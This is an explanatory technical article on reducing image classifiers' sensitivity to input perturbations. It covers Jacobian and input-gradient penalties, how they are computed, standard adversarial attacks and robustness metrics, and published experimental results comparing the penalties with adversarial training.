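# Jacobian regularisation and randomised smoothing: two ways to reduce a classifier's sensitivity to input perturbations

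## Input sensitivity, margins and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a function, learned from labelled examples, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a class. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues, and independently Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed that a deliberate change to the input can make a classifier return the wrong class. Szegedy's group found that in deep networks the change can be too small for a person to see, and named the altered input an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and notes that changes that cause errors rarely arise by chance unless they are large. Someone usually has to search for these worst-case changes.

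Jacobian regularisation and randomised smoothing aim to make a classifier less sensitive to input perturbations. During training, Jacobian regularisation penalises the slope of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input when the classifier is in use, then uses the vote to calculate a distance from the input within which the answer provably cannot change.

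### Scores, probabilities and loss

The input is a vector x of d numbers. A classifier with C classes computes a vector f(x) of C scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest score. For CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive its images at 224 × 224 pixels, so d is 150,528.

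The softmax function turns the scores z into positive numbers that sum to one and serve as probabilities: p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k), where the sum runs over all classes k. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if that class is correct and 2.13 if it is not.

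*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) rewrites this loss as log(1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_y)), where the sum is over the wrong classes only. This form shows that the loss depends only on differences between scores. Lowering the loss widens the correct class's lead at the training images, but the loss has no term for how quickly that lead shrinks as the input moves away from them.

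### The size of a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation of an input x is a vector δ, within a stated set of allowed changes, for which the classifier assigns x + δ to the wrong class. The set is usually a ball, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, in one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any component, so an ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change by up to ε at once.

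Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, set ℓ∞ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the ℓ2 scale with a perturbation of length 1.0, which could change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8.

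Results in the two norms are not interchangeable. Changing every component of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 limit in the same ranking. For ImageNet at 4/255, the ℓ2 length is about 6.1.

### Slope, margin and distance to the boundary

The first-order expansion f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ approximates a classifier's scores after a small perturbation δ. J is the matrix whose entry in row c and column i is the derivative of the score for class c with respect to input component i. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) calls it the input-output Jacobian. For CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. The expansion omits terms that grow with the square of δ's length, so it becomes less reliable as δ gets longer.

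The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the predicted class c's lead over another class k by (J_c − J_k)·δ, where J_c and J_k are the rows of the Jacobian for the two classes. The prediction flips when δ reduces c's lead over any other class by more than the original gap between their logits. Stability therefore depends on both the Jacobian and the margin. For example, dividing every logit by ten makes both ten times smaller and leaves every prediction unchanged.

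The Jacobian describes the slope at one point, while the Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in the input space. If L is known, the margin at x divided by √2·L is an ℓ2 distance within which the prediction cannot change. Brau and colleagues use this result to explain Lipschitz-bounded networks, which are designed to keep L below a known value.

A two-class linear classifier computes a single score, w·x + b, and predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The score's slope is w everywhere, so the first-order expansion has no error, and the ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If w = (3, 4) and an input's score is 2, then ‖w‖ = 5 and the distance is 2/5 = 0.4.

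The shortest path to the boundary is in the direction opposite to w. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the step as minus the score times w, divided by ‖w‖², which here is (−0.24, −0.32). This step lowers the score by 0.72 + 1.28 = 2, exactly to zero. No shorter step in ℓ2 norm can change the prediction, but any slightly longer step in this direction will. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2/7, or about 0.29. With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to the difference between the winning class's weights and each rival's, and the distance is the one to the nearest of the resulting boundaries.

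The linear case also shows why small input changes can move a score so far. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed that changing every component by ε, with signs that match the weights, moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of components, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. For example, with 3,072 weights of absolute value 0.1 and an ε of 8/255, matched signs move the score by about 9.6, while random signs typically move it by about 0.17 because most of the changes cancel.

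A deep network's Jacobian differs from one input to the next, and its decision boundary curves. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that finding the smallest perturbation that changes the class is then typically a non-convex problem, with no tractable way to compute the true minimum. DeepFool approximates it by treating the network as linear at the current point, stepping to the boundary of that linear model, and repeating until the class changes. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network of the time, the average perturbation had a norm 0.19% as large as the image's. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, so the norm of each one it finds is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

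### Attacks and adversarial training

Most attacks fix ε and search the ε-ball around the input x for a point with high loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step to x + ε·sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This step is the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε for two-class logistic regression, but it only roughly approximates the worst case for a deep network.

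Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving the point back to the nearest place inside the ball after each step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better.

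That conjecture has needed some qualification. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two PGD variants that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier attacks failed. In tests on 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under a well-tuned fixed-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss. Using the self-adjusting version lowered this only to 54.0%, while also changing the loss function lowered it to 48.5%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

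Adversarial training trains a network on images perturbed by an attack. Mądry and colleagues define its goal as finding the network parameters that minimise the highest loss any allowed perturbation can cause, averaged over the training examples. In practice, PGD is used to find an approximately worst-case perturbation for each example. Random noise is a poor substitute for these perturbations. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such examples, whereas training with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size left errors of 86.2% and 90.4%.

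The method has improved a good deal since. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ ranking, the most robust of which reaches 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifier in the same comparison reaches 99.5% on unaltered images, so robustness still comes with lower accuracy on those images.

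### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. A certified radius is a distance from an input within which the prediction provably does not change. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated value.

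A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report results for an adversarially trained ResNet-101 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Its clean accuracy is 71.0%, and its robust accuracy is 46.5% under 100-step PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The network and images are the same in both tests, so the 4.3-point gap arises only because PGD is the weaker attack. For a larger network, Swin-L, the gap is 1.6 points.

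True robustness is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, so it is impractical for large ones. An attack gives an upper bound, since each success shows that an input is not robust, but a failure does not prove that an input is robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) combines this upper bound with a lower bound from proofs. If 450 of 1,000 test images withstand an attack and proofs cover 300, true robustness lies between 30% and 45%. Both bounds must be for the same classifier, norm and radius. This matters for randomised smoothing because the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, is a different function from the network inside it.

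An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. When the probability of the correct class is almost exactly one, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all logits by a large constant causes this without changing any of the classifier's decisions. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero in almost every component. Dividing its logits by a constant let PGD find many more adversarial examples.

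Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial inputs exist nearby. It was widespread in early work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on it. Two years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a model that withstands it may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for that model.

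Robust accuracy is also an average, and Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, argue that it hides the inputs that are easiest to attack. They gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, choosing images near a decision boundary, and trained a network adversarially. They then searched for small perturbations that would make the network predict the original labels. The search succeeded for 91.1% of the planted images that the network had learned to mislabel, while a conventional attack succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images. The higher figure shows how much more vulnerable the worst cases can be than the average, but it does not estimate everyday risk because the planted cases are artificial.

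Jung and Szyller also distinguish the two kinds of claim by what would refute them. A single adversarial example inside a certified radius would refute the certificate, but one more adversarial example would not refute a robust accuracy of 60%, which already allows for failures.

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that it does not establish that the prediction is correct, because a classifier that is confidently wrong at x can be certified to stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy partly addresses this by counting only test inputs that the classifier labels correctly, but it still assumes that the correct label is the same everywhere within the radius.

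In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that perturbations within a certified radius can change an image's true label. They took an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 and altered digits, within that radius, until people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images produced by an automated procedure and 12% of those the researchers made by hand. Its certificates were still valid, but the predictions they guaranteed to be stable were often wrong. A radius of 0.4 is very large, since it lets every pixel change by about 102 of 255 brightness levels. The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which networks had become robust at such distances. At a radius of 8/255, it is much safer to assume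 that the label stays the same.

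## How a Jacobian penalty is computed and added to training

Slope penalties add a term to the cross-entropy loss to discourage rapid changes in a network's outputs around a training image. An input-gradient penalty limits the slope of the loss, which is a single number, while a Jacobian penalty limits the slopes of all the class scores. Both require differentiating the network twice during training, and much of the research on these penalties has tried to reduce the computation this takes.

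### Penalising the slope of the loss

Double backpropagation is the earliest penalty of this kind that Hoffman and colleagues know of. Drucker and Le Cun introduced it in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), long before anyone had described adversarial examples. Backpropagation computes derivatives by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the network's output back to its input. Drucker and Le Cun wanted small input changes to leave the output nearly unchanged, because they expected such a network to do better on new data. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), they reported that the method produced smaller weights than ordinary training.

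Their loss was a squared error. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, restated the method for cross-entropy and tested it against attacks. If ℓ(x) is the loss on a training image x with its correct label, training minimises the sum over all training images of

ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖²

where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by ∇ℓ(x)·δ, which is at most ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ times the length of δ. A small gradient therefore limits how much a small perturbation can raise the loss.

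Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, connect this penalty to adversarial training. Suppose an attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss minus ‖δ‖²/(2c), so that a larger c allows larger perturbations. If the loss is linear near x, the best choice is δ = c∇ℓ(x), which raises the attacker's objective by (c/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖² above ℓ(x). Training against this attacker is then the same as training with an input-gradient penalty. Real losses are curved, but they show that a penalty with a larger λ still gives an upper bound on the attacker's objective if c is small enough.

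### Penalising the slopes of all the scores

To penalise the input-output Jacobian J, Hoffman and colleagues minimise the average of

ℓ(x) + (λ/2)‖J(x)‖²

over each mini-batch, the small group of images that training uses for one update of the weights. Here ‖J‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries. Values of λ from different papers are not directly comparable. Ross and Doshi-Velez have no factor of ½, for example, and Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, take the square root of the sum over all training images.

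The chain rule shows how the two penalties are related. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score for class k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the loss is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian:

∇ℓ = Σ (p_k − y_k) J_k

When the network is confident and correct, every weight in this sum is close to zero, so the gradient is small even if the Jacobian is large.

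For example, suppose there are two classes and two input components, with J = diag(3, 1). The first score rises by 3 per unit of the first component, the second score rises by 1 per unit of the second, and ‖J‖² = 9 + 1 = 10. If the first class is correct and the scores are 2 and 0, the weights are −0.12 and 0.12, and ‖∇ℓ‖² is 0.14. If the scores are 6 and 0 with the same Jacobian, ‖∇ℓ‖² falls to 0.00006. The Jacobian penalty is the same in both cases, but the input-gradient penalty is about 2,300 times smaller in the second, although the distance to the boundary is only three times larger to first order.

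Neither penalty measures robustness by itself, because scaling down the logits can shrink either one without moving the decision boundary. With the Jacobian penalty, the cross-entropy term discourages this, because scaling down the logits also shrinks the margins, which raises the loss.

Jakubovitz and Giryes show that, to first order, the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is at least the margin divided by √2·‖J‖. In the example with scores of 2 and 0, this lower bound is 2/(√2·√10), or about 0.45, while the first-order distance is 0.63. The bound is loose because only differences between rows of the Jacobian can change a prediction, while the norm also includes any slope that all the scores share.

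The cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko addresses this by penalising the differences between rows instead. Jakubovitz and Giryes object that it involves a norm for every pair of classes, which means 45 norms for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. However, the differences all come from the same rows, so the penalty needs no more backward passes through the network than the exact Jacobian penalty.

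### One training step

A training step with either penalty has four parts:

1. The forward pass computes the scores and the loss from the image.
2. A backward pass computes the derivative of the loss, or of a score, with respect to the image.
3. The program squares and sums these derivatives, multiplies the result by λ (or λ/2), and adds it to the loss.
4. A second differentiation gives the derivative of this total with respect to the weights, and the optimiser updates the weights.

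Training with a Jacobian penalty differs from ordinary training in how the weight gradient is computed. The penalty uses derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its input, and these derivatives depend on the weights. The program must therefore differentiate through the backward pass that computes them, as well as through the forward pass. The resulting gradient contains mixed second derivatives, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights.

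Suppose a network has one input, x = 0.5, two weights, a = 2 and b = 1, and the score z = a·tanh(bx). The slope of the score with respect to x is J = ab(1 − tanh²(bx)), or about 1.57. The penalty J²/2 has a derivative of 1.24 with respect to a and 1.33 with respect to b. The derivative for b has two parts because b both multiplies the slope and determines where the input falls on the tanh curve. Subtracting 0.1 times each derivative from its weight changes a to 1.88 and b to 0.87, which lowers the slope to 1.36. In a full training step, the derivatives of the loss would also affect both updates.

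If the network were linear, with z = ax, the slope would be a and the penalty would be λa²/2. This is weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights. In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian penalty differs from weight decay. Flake and Pearlmutter (1999) point out in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* that large weights in such a network do not always produce large derivatives, nor small weights small ones.

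Flake and Pearlmutter also showed that the second differentiation has a limited cost. Their algorithm computes the exact weight gradient of ½‖uJ‖², where u is a chosen vector with one entry per class. It makes four passes:

- an ordinary forward pass
- a backward pass that starts from u and produces uJ at the input
- a forward pass that computes how each unit changes as the input moves in the direction uJ
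- a backward pass through those changes, which gives the derivatives for the weights

Each pass takes about as long as an ordinary one, so the total time is a fixed multiple of the time needed to compute an ordinary gradient, whatever the size of the network. This covers only one vector u, however, and the full Jacobian norm involves as many vectors as there are classes.

### Why the exact norm needs one backward pass per class

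A backward pass returns the gradient of one number. The loss is one number, so the input-gradient penalty needs only one such pass. The Jacobian of a C-class network has C rows, each of which is the gradient of a different score, and

‖J‖² = ‖J_1‖² + ‖J_2‖² + … + ‖J_C‖²

Computing this sum exactly takes C backward passes, which is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Forward differentiation, which carries derivatives from the input towards the output, takes more passes because it produces one column of the Jacobian at a time, and the Jacobian for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 columns. Storing the full Jacobian also takes a lot of memory. For one ImageNet image of the usual size, it has about 150 million entries, which take up about 600 megabytes at four bytes each.

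Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with the exact sum. Their theory was based on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a small input change. Computing its derivative requires a slow matrix decomposition at every step, so they used the Frobenius norm ‖J‖ instead. The squared spectral norm is at most ‖J‖² and at least ‖J‖² divided by the rank of J. For J = diag(3, 1), it is 9, which lies between 10/2 = 5 and 10. Lowering the Frobenius norm therefore lowers an upper bound on the worst-case stretch, but the bound can be well above the true value when the Jacobian has many rows of similar size.

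For larger problems, Sokolić and colleagues used a penalty that needed less computation. For each training image, they picked one class at random and penalised the gradient of its score with respect to a given layer's input rather than to the image. They treated that input as a constant, so the penalty adjusts only the layer's own weights. This takes one extra gradient per image, but the penalty is no longer the norm of the input-output Jacobian.

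### Estimating the norm with a random projection

Hoffman and colleagues kept the input-output Jacobian and estimated its norm with a single backward pass. They draw a random vector v of length one, with one entry per class, and multiply it by the scores to get a single number, v·z. The gradient of v·z with respect to the input is vJ, a random mixture of the Jacobian's rows. Averaged over all directions of v,

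‖J‖² = C · E‖vJ‖²

To see why, expand the squared length of vJ:

‖vJ‖² = Σ v_k² ‖J_k‖² + Σ v_k v_l (J_k·J_l)

where the second sum is over pairs of different classes. Every direction of v is equally likely, so v_k is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the value of v_l, and the products v_k v_l average to zero. The squares v_k² always add up to one and are all alike on average, so each averages 1/C. This leaves E‖vJ‖² = ‖J‖²/C, and multiplying by C recovers the norm.

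For J = diag(3, 1), the true value is 10 and C is 2. The vector v = (1, 0) gives vJ = (3, 0) and an estimate of 2 × 9 = 18, while v = (0, 1) gives vJ = (0, 1) and an estimate of 2 × 1 = 2. Other directions give values in between, and the average over all directions is 10.

The formula that Hoffman and colleagues print for averaging several projections omits the factor C, although their derivation and algorithm both include it. Code that follows the printed formula would make the penalty 10 times too weak on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times too weak on ImageNet for the same λ.

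The program draws a separate v for each image in the mini-batch by sampling C numbers from a standard normal distribution and dividing them by the length of the resulting vector. It then sums v·z over the mini-batch, so one backward pass covers every image.

A single estimate can be far from the true value, as 18 and 2 are from 10. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the relative variance, which is the variance divided by the square of the true value, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) for any Jacobian. With ten classes this is 1.5, so the standard deviation can be as large as 1.2 times the true value. Averaging over a mini-batch of 100 images with similar Jacobian norms reduces this to about 12% of the true value. A simpler method picks one class at random and multiplies its squared gradient norm by C. This is also correct on average, but its relative variance can be as high as C − 1, or 999 for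 ImageNet, when one row of the Jacobian is much larger than the rest.

In practice, one projection appears to be enough. Hoffman and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with mini-batches of 100, using either the exact norm or an estimate from one or three projections, and found negligible differences in test accuracy and the final Jacobian norm. They credit Dániel Varga and colleagues with using the same estimator in 2017, and add an analysis of its error.

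### Avoiding the second differentiation

Finlay and Oberman found double backpropagation too slow for large networks and replaced it with a finite difference, which estimates a slope from two nearby values of a function. Their method applies to the input-gradient penalty. It relies on the fact that the slope of the loss in the direction of its own gradient equals the length of the gradient. If d is the gradient divided by its length and h is a small step, then

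‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

The program first runs a backward pass to find d. It then treats d as a constant, computes the loss at x and at x + hd, and differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights by ordinary backpropagation, so it never has to differentiate through an earlier backward pass.

Treating d as a constant introduces no error to first order, even though the gradient's direction depends on the weights. The slope is steepest along d, so turning d slightly leaves the slope almost unchanged.

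The remaining error comes from curvature. For example, if ℓ(x) = x², the true slope at x = 1 is 2. With h = 0.01, the value Finlay and Oberman used, the finite difference gives (1.0201 − 1)/0.01 = 2.01. They argue that this error is useful because penalising it also discourages the slope from changing nearby. However, this direct effect covers a distance of only 0.01, a fiftieth of the ℓ2 distance of 0.5 used for the CIFAR-10 ranking.

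The method can also be adapted to attacks in the ℓ∞ norm, where the relevant measure of the gradient is the sum of its components' absolute values. Each component of d is then the sign of the corresponding gradient component, divided by √N, where N is the number of components. The finite difference estimates the square of that sum, divided by N, so λ must be chosen to account for the factor of 1/N.

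### Measured training cost

Sokolić and colleagues timed the exact and per-layer penalties, Hoffman and colleagues timed random projections, and Finlay and Oberman timed finite differences and adversarial training. The table gives each training time as a multiple of that study's training time without a penalty or attack.

| Method | Network and data | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Jacobian norm | Small convolutional network, MNIST | 10 |
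| One random projection | LeNet, MNIST | about 1.3 |
| One random projection | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | about 2 |
| Per-layer penalty, one random class | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.6 |
| Finite-difference input-gradient penalty | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 |
| Finite-difference input-gradient penalty | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Adversarial training with seven attack steps | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | 5.3 to 5.9 |

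The studies used different hardware and software, so small differences between their results mean little. The factor of two was the largest that Hoffman and colleagues observed for their method. Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet networks took about 33 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary network. Finlay and Oberman also report that finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

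Applying the penalty for only part of training also saves time. Jakubovitz and Giryes first train a network normally, then add the Jacobian penalty in a second phase, which lets them start from an existing network.

### Layer-wise penalties

Before these estimators existed, researchers avoided computing the full Jacobian by penalising each layer separately. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave the full Jacobian penalty as the ideal objective but considered it too computationally demanding. Instead, they summed the norms of the layers' own Jacobians, each of which contains the derivatives of one layer's outputs with respect to its inputs.

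By the chain rule, the input-output Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so its norm is at most the product of their norms. Making every layer's Jacobian small therefore makes the input-output Jacobian small, but the input-output Jacobian can also be small when the layers' Jacobians are large.

A small example shows how a layer-wise penalty differs from a Jacobian penalty. Let r(t) be the larger of t and 0, and let a network compute z = r(10x) − r(10x − 1). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.1 and then stays flat. At a training point x = 0.5, the two hidden units both have a slope of 10, but they cancel, so the slope of the output and the Jacobian penalty are both zero. The squared norms of the layers' Jacobians are 200 and 2, so the layer-wise penalty is 202. Making the first layer's weights smaller and the second layer's larger, without changing the function,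 can lower this penalty to 40 but no further. The layer-wise penalty therefore discourages this function even though its output is already flat at the training point.

The main objection to layer-wise penalties is that they restrict what a network can learn. Hoffman and colleagues argue that they do this more than a penalty on the input-output Jacobian does, and Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that their own method limits the network's capacity. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) adds that the layer-wise penalty tends to lower test accuracy and can be hard to compute efficiently when layers are wide. In Gu and Rigazio's experiments, the error on unaltered MNIST digits rose by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points in three of four networks. They did not train networks with the full penalty for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from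 penalising each layer separately.

The approach is still in use. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalises the average over layers of

Σ φ′(s_i)² ‖W_i‖²

where s_i is the input to unit i, φ′ is the slope of the unit's activation function at that input, and W_i is the unit's vector of weights. For a fully connected layer, this is exactly the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian. Every quantity in it is available during the forward pass, so the penalty takes a few lines of code and needs no derivative with respect to the input.

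Martnishn defends the layer-wise form by arguing that a network with a modest overall slope can still contain layers that strongly amplify their inputs, which an input-gradient penalty would miss. This argument is weak for robustness to small input perturbations, because their effect on the output depends, to first order, only on the product of the layers' Jacobians. It may matter more for generalisation, which the study measured. Across 960 training runs on small fully connected networks, average accuracy was 76.7% with DREG, 76.4% with an input-gradient penalty and 76.3% with no penalty. The runs included noisy data but no adversarial attacks and no penalty on the full input-output Jacobian.

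## Measured effects of Jacobian penalties on robustness and clean accuracy

The first tests of Jacobian penalties used small networks, small images and attacks now considered weak. Later tests used larger networks and stronger attacks. On ImageNet, a penalised network has come within five percentage points of an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, but lost about six points of clean accuracy.

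### Early experiments on small images

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the input-gradient penalty with a small convolutional network on MNIST, notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They attacked the network with FGSM, a version of FGSM that moves an image towards a chosen wrong class, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels.

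Ross and Doshi-Velez's main result concerns transferred examples, which an attacker creates using one network and then tries on another. Penalised networks classified these more accurately than undefended networks. They also generally beat networks trained on FGSM examples once each pixel could change by more than 0.3, or about 77 of 255 brightness levels. Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledged that the penalised networks still seemed vulnerable to an attacker who could compute those networks' gradients.

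They also altered images until a network predicted a chosen wrong digit, then asked 11 people which digit each image looked like. For MNIST, people picked the chosen wrong digit for 16.4% of the images made to fool the penalised network and 2.0% of those made to fool an ordinary one. For SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. This suggests that fooling the penalised network more often required a real change to the digit, but the study was too small to confirm this.

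Jakubovitz and Giryes tested the Jacobian penalty on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the ratio of each DeepFool perturbation's length to the image's length. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by the average ratio.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1%, 20.7% | 88.8%, 1.21% | 59.6%, 0.61% |
| Adversarial training | 99.0%, 22.4% | 88.9%, 1.23% | 60.7%, 1.23% |
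| Input-gradient penalty | 99.3%, 23.4% | 88.6%, 1.43% | 62.6%, 0.76% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.6%, 29.0% | 88.9%, 2.08% | not run |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.4%, 34.2% | 89.2%, 3.42% | 59.2%, 1.55% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.0%, 36.3% | 88.5%, 6.03% | 60.4%, 3.34% |

The Jacobian penalty made the average perturbation 1.7 times longer on MNIST, 2.8 times longer on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 times longer on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each dataset. Penalising the Jacobian of an earlier layer's outputs worked less well. On MNIST, the ratio was 28.2% when the penalty covered the network up to its last hidden layer and 23.2% when it stopped one layer sooner.

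The Jacobian penalty also gave the highest accuracy under FGSM, but on MNIST the input-gradient penalty was more robust to JSMA. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute the JSMA result to a mismatch of norms. The Frobenius norm relates to the ℓ2 length of a perturbation, while JSMA is designed to change as few pixels as possible and can change each one a lot.

Hoffman and colleagues added the Jacobian penalty to LeNet, a small convolutional network, with λ = 0.01. On MNIST, the average Jacobian norm on test images fell from 32.9 to 1.1. Clean accuracy was 98.9% without the penalty and 99.0% with it, a difference within the variation between their five training runs. Weight decay alone lowered the norm to 4.6, with a clean accuracy of 99.2%.

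On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the Jacobian norm of a somewhat larger network from 115.1 to 4.0 and its clean accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy to 80.7% but also raised the norm to 184.2. A network can become more accurate on clean images while also becoming more sensitive to small input changes.

Hoffman and colleagues attacked these networks with random noise, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses an optimiser to search for the smallest successful perturbation. On MNIST, the penalised network withstood all three better than the unpenalised ones, and it withstood PGD and Carlini–Wagner better than an adversarially trained network. In a preliminary ImageNet test with one training run per setting, the penalty also increased resistance to PGD and Carlini–Wagner, but brought no visible improvement against random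 noise.

These results are weak evidence by later standards. FGSM takes only one step, and transferred examples test only attackers who lack access to the network. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner give only upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the Carlini–Wagner attack found no adversarial example at any distance for some images, and Hoffman and colleagues said that they had not tuned it carefully. All three studies predate AutoAttack.

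The adversarial training in these comparisons was also weak. Hoffman and colleagues trained on single-step examples with a maximum change of 0.01 per pixel, or about 2.5 brightness levels. In Jakubovitz and Giryes's CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training lengthened the average DeepFool perturbation by less than 2%. These comparisons therefore do not show that a penalty can beat adversarial training with a multi-step attack.

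### Comparison with multi-step adversarial training

Finlay and Oberman compared an input-gradient penalty suited to ℓ∞ attacks with seven-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD, Carlini–Wagner and two attacks designed to work when gradients are uninformative. For each image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation from any of the four attacks.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
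|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

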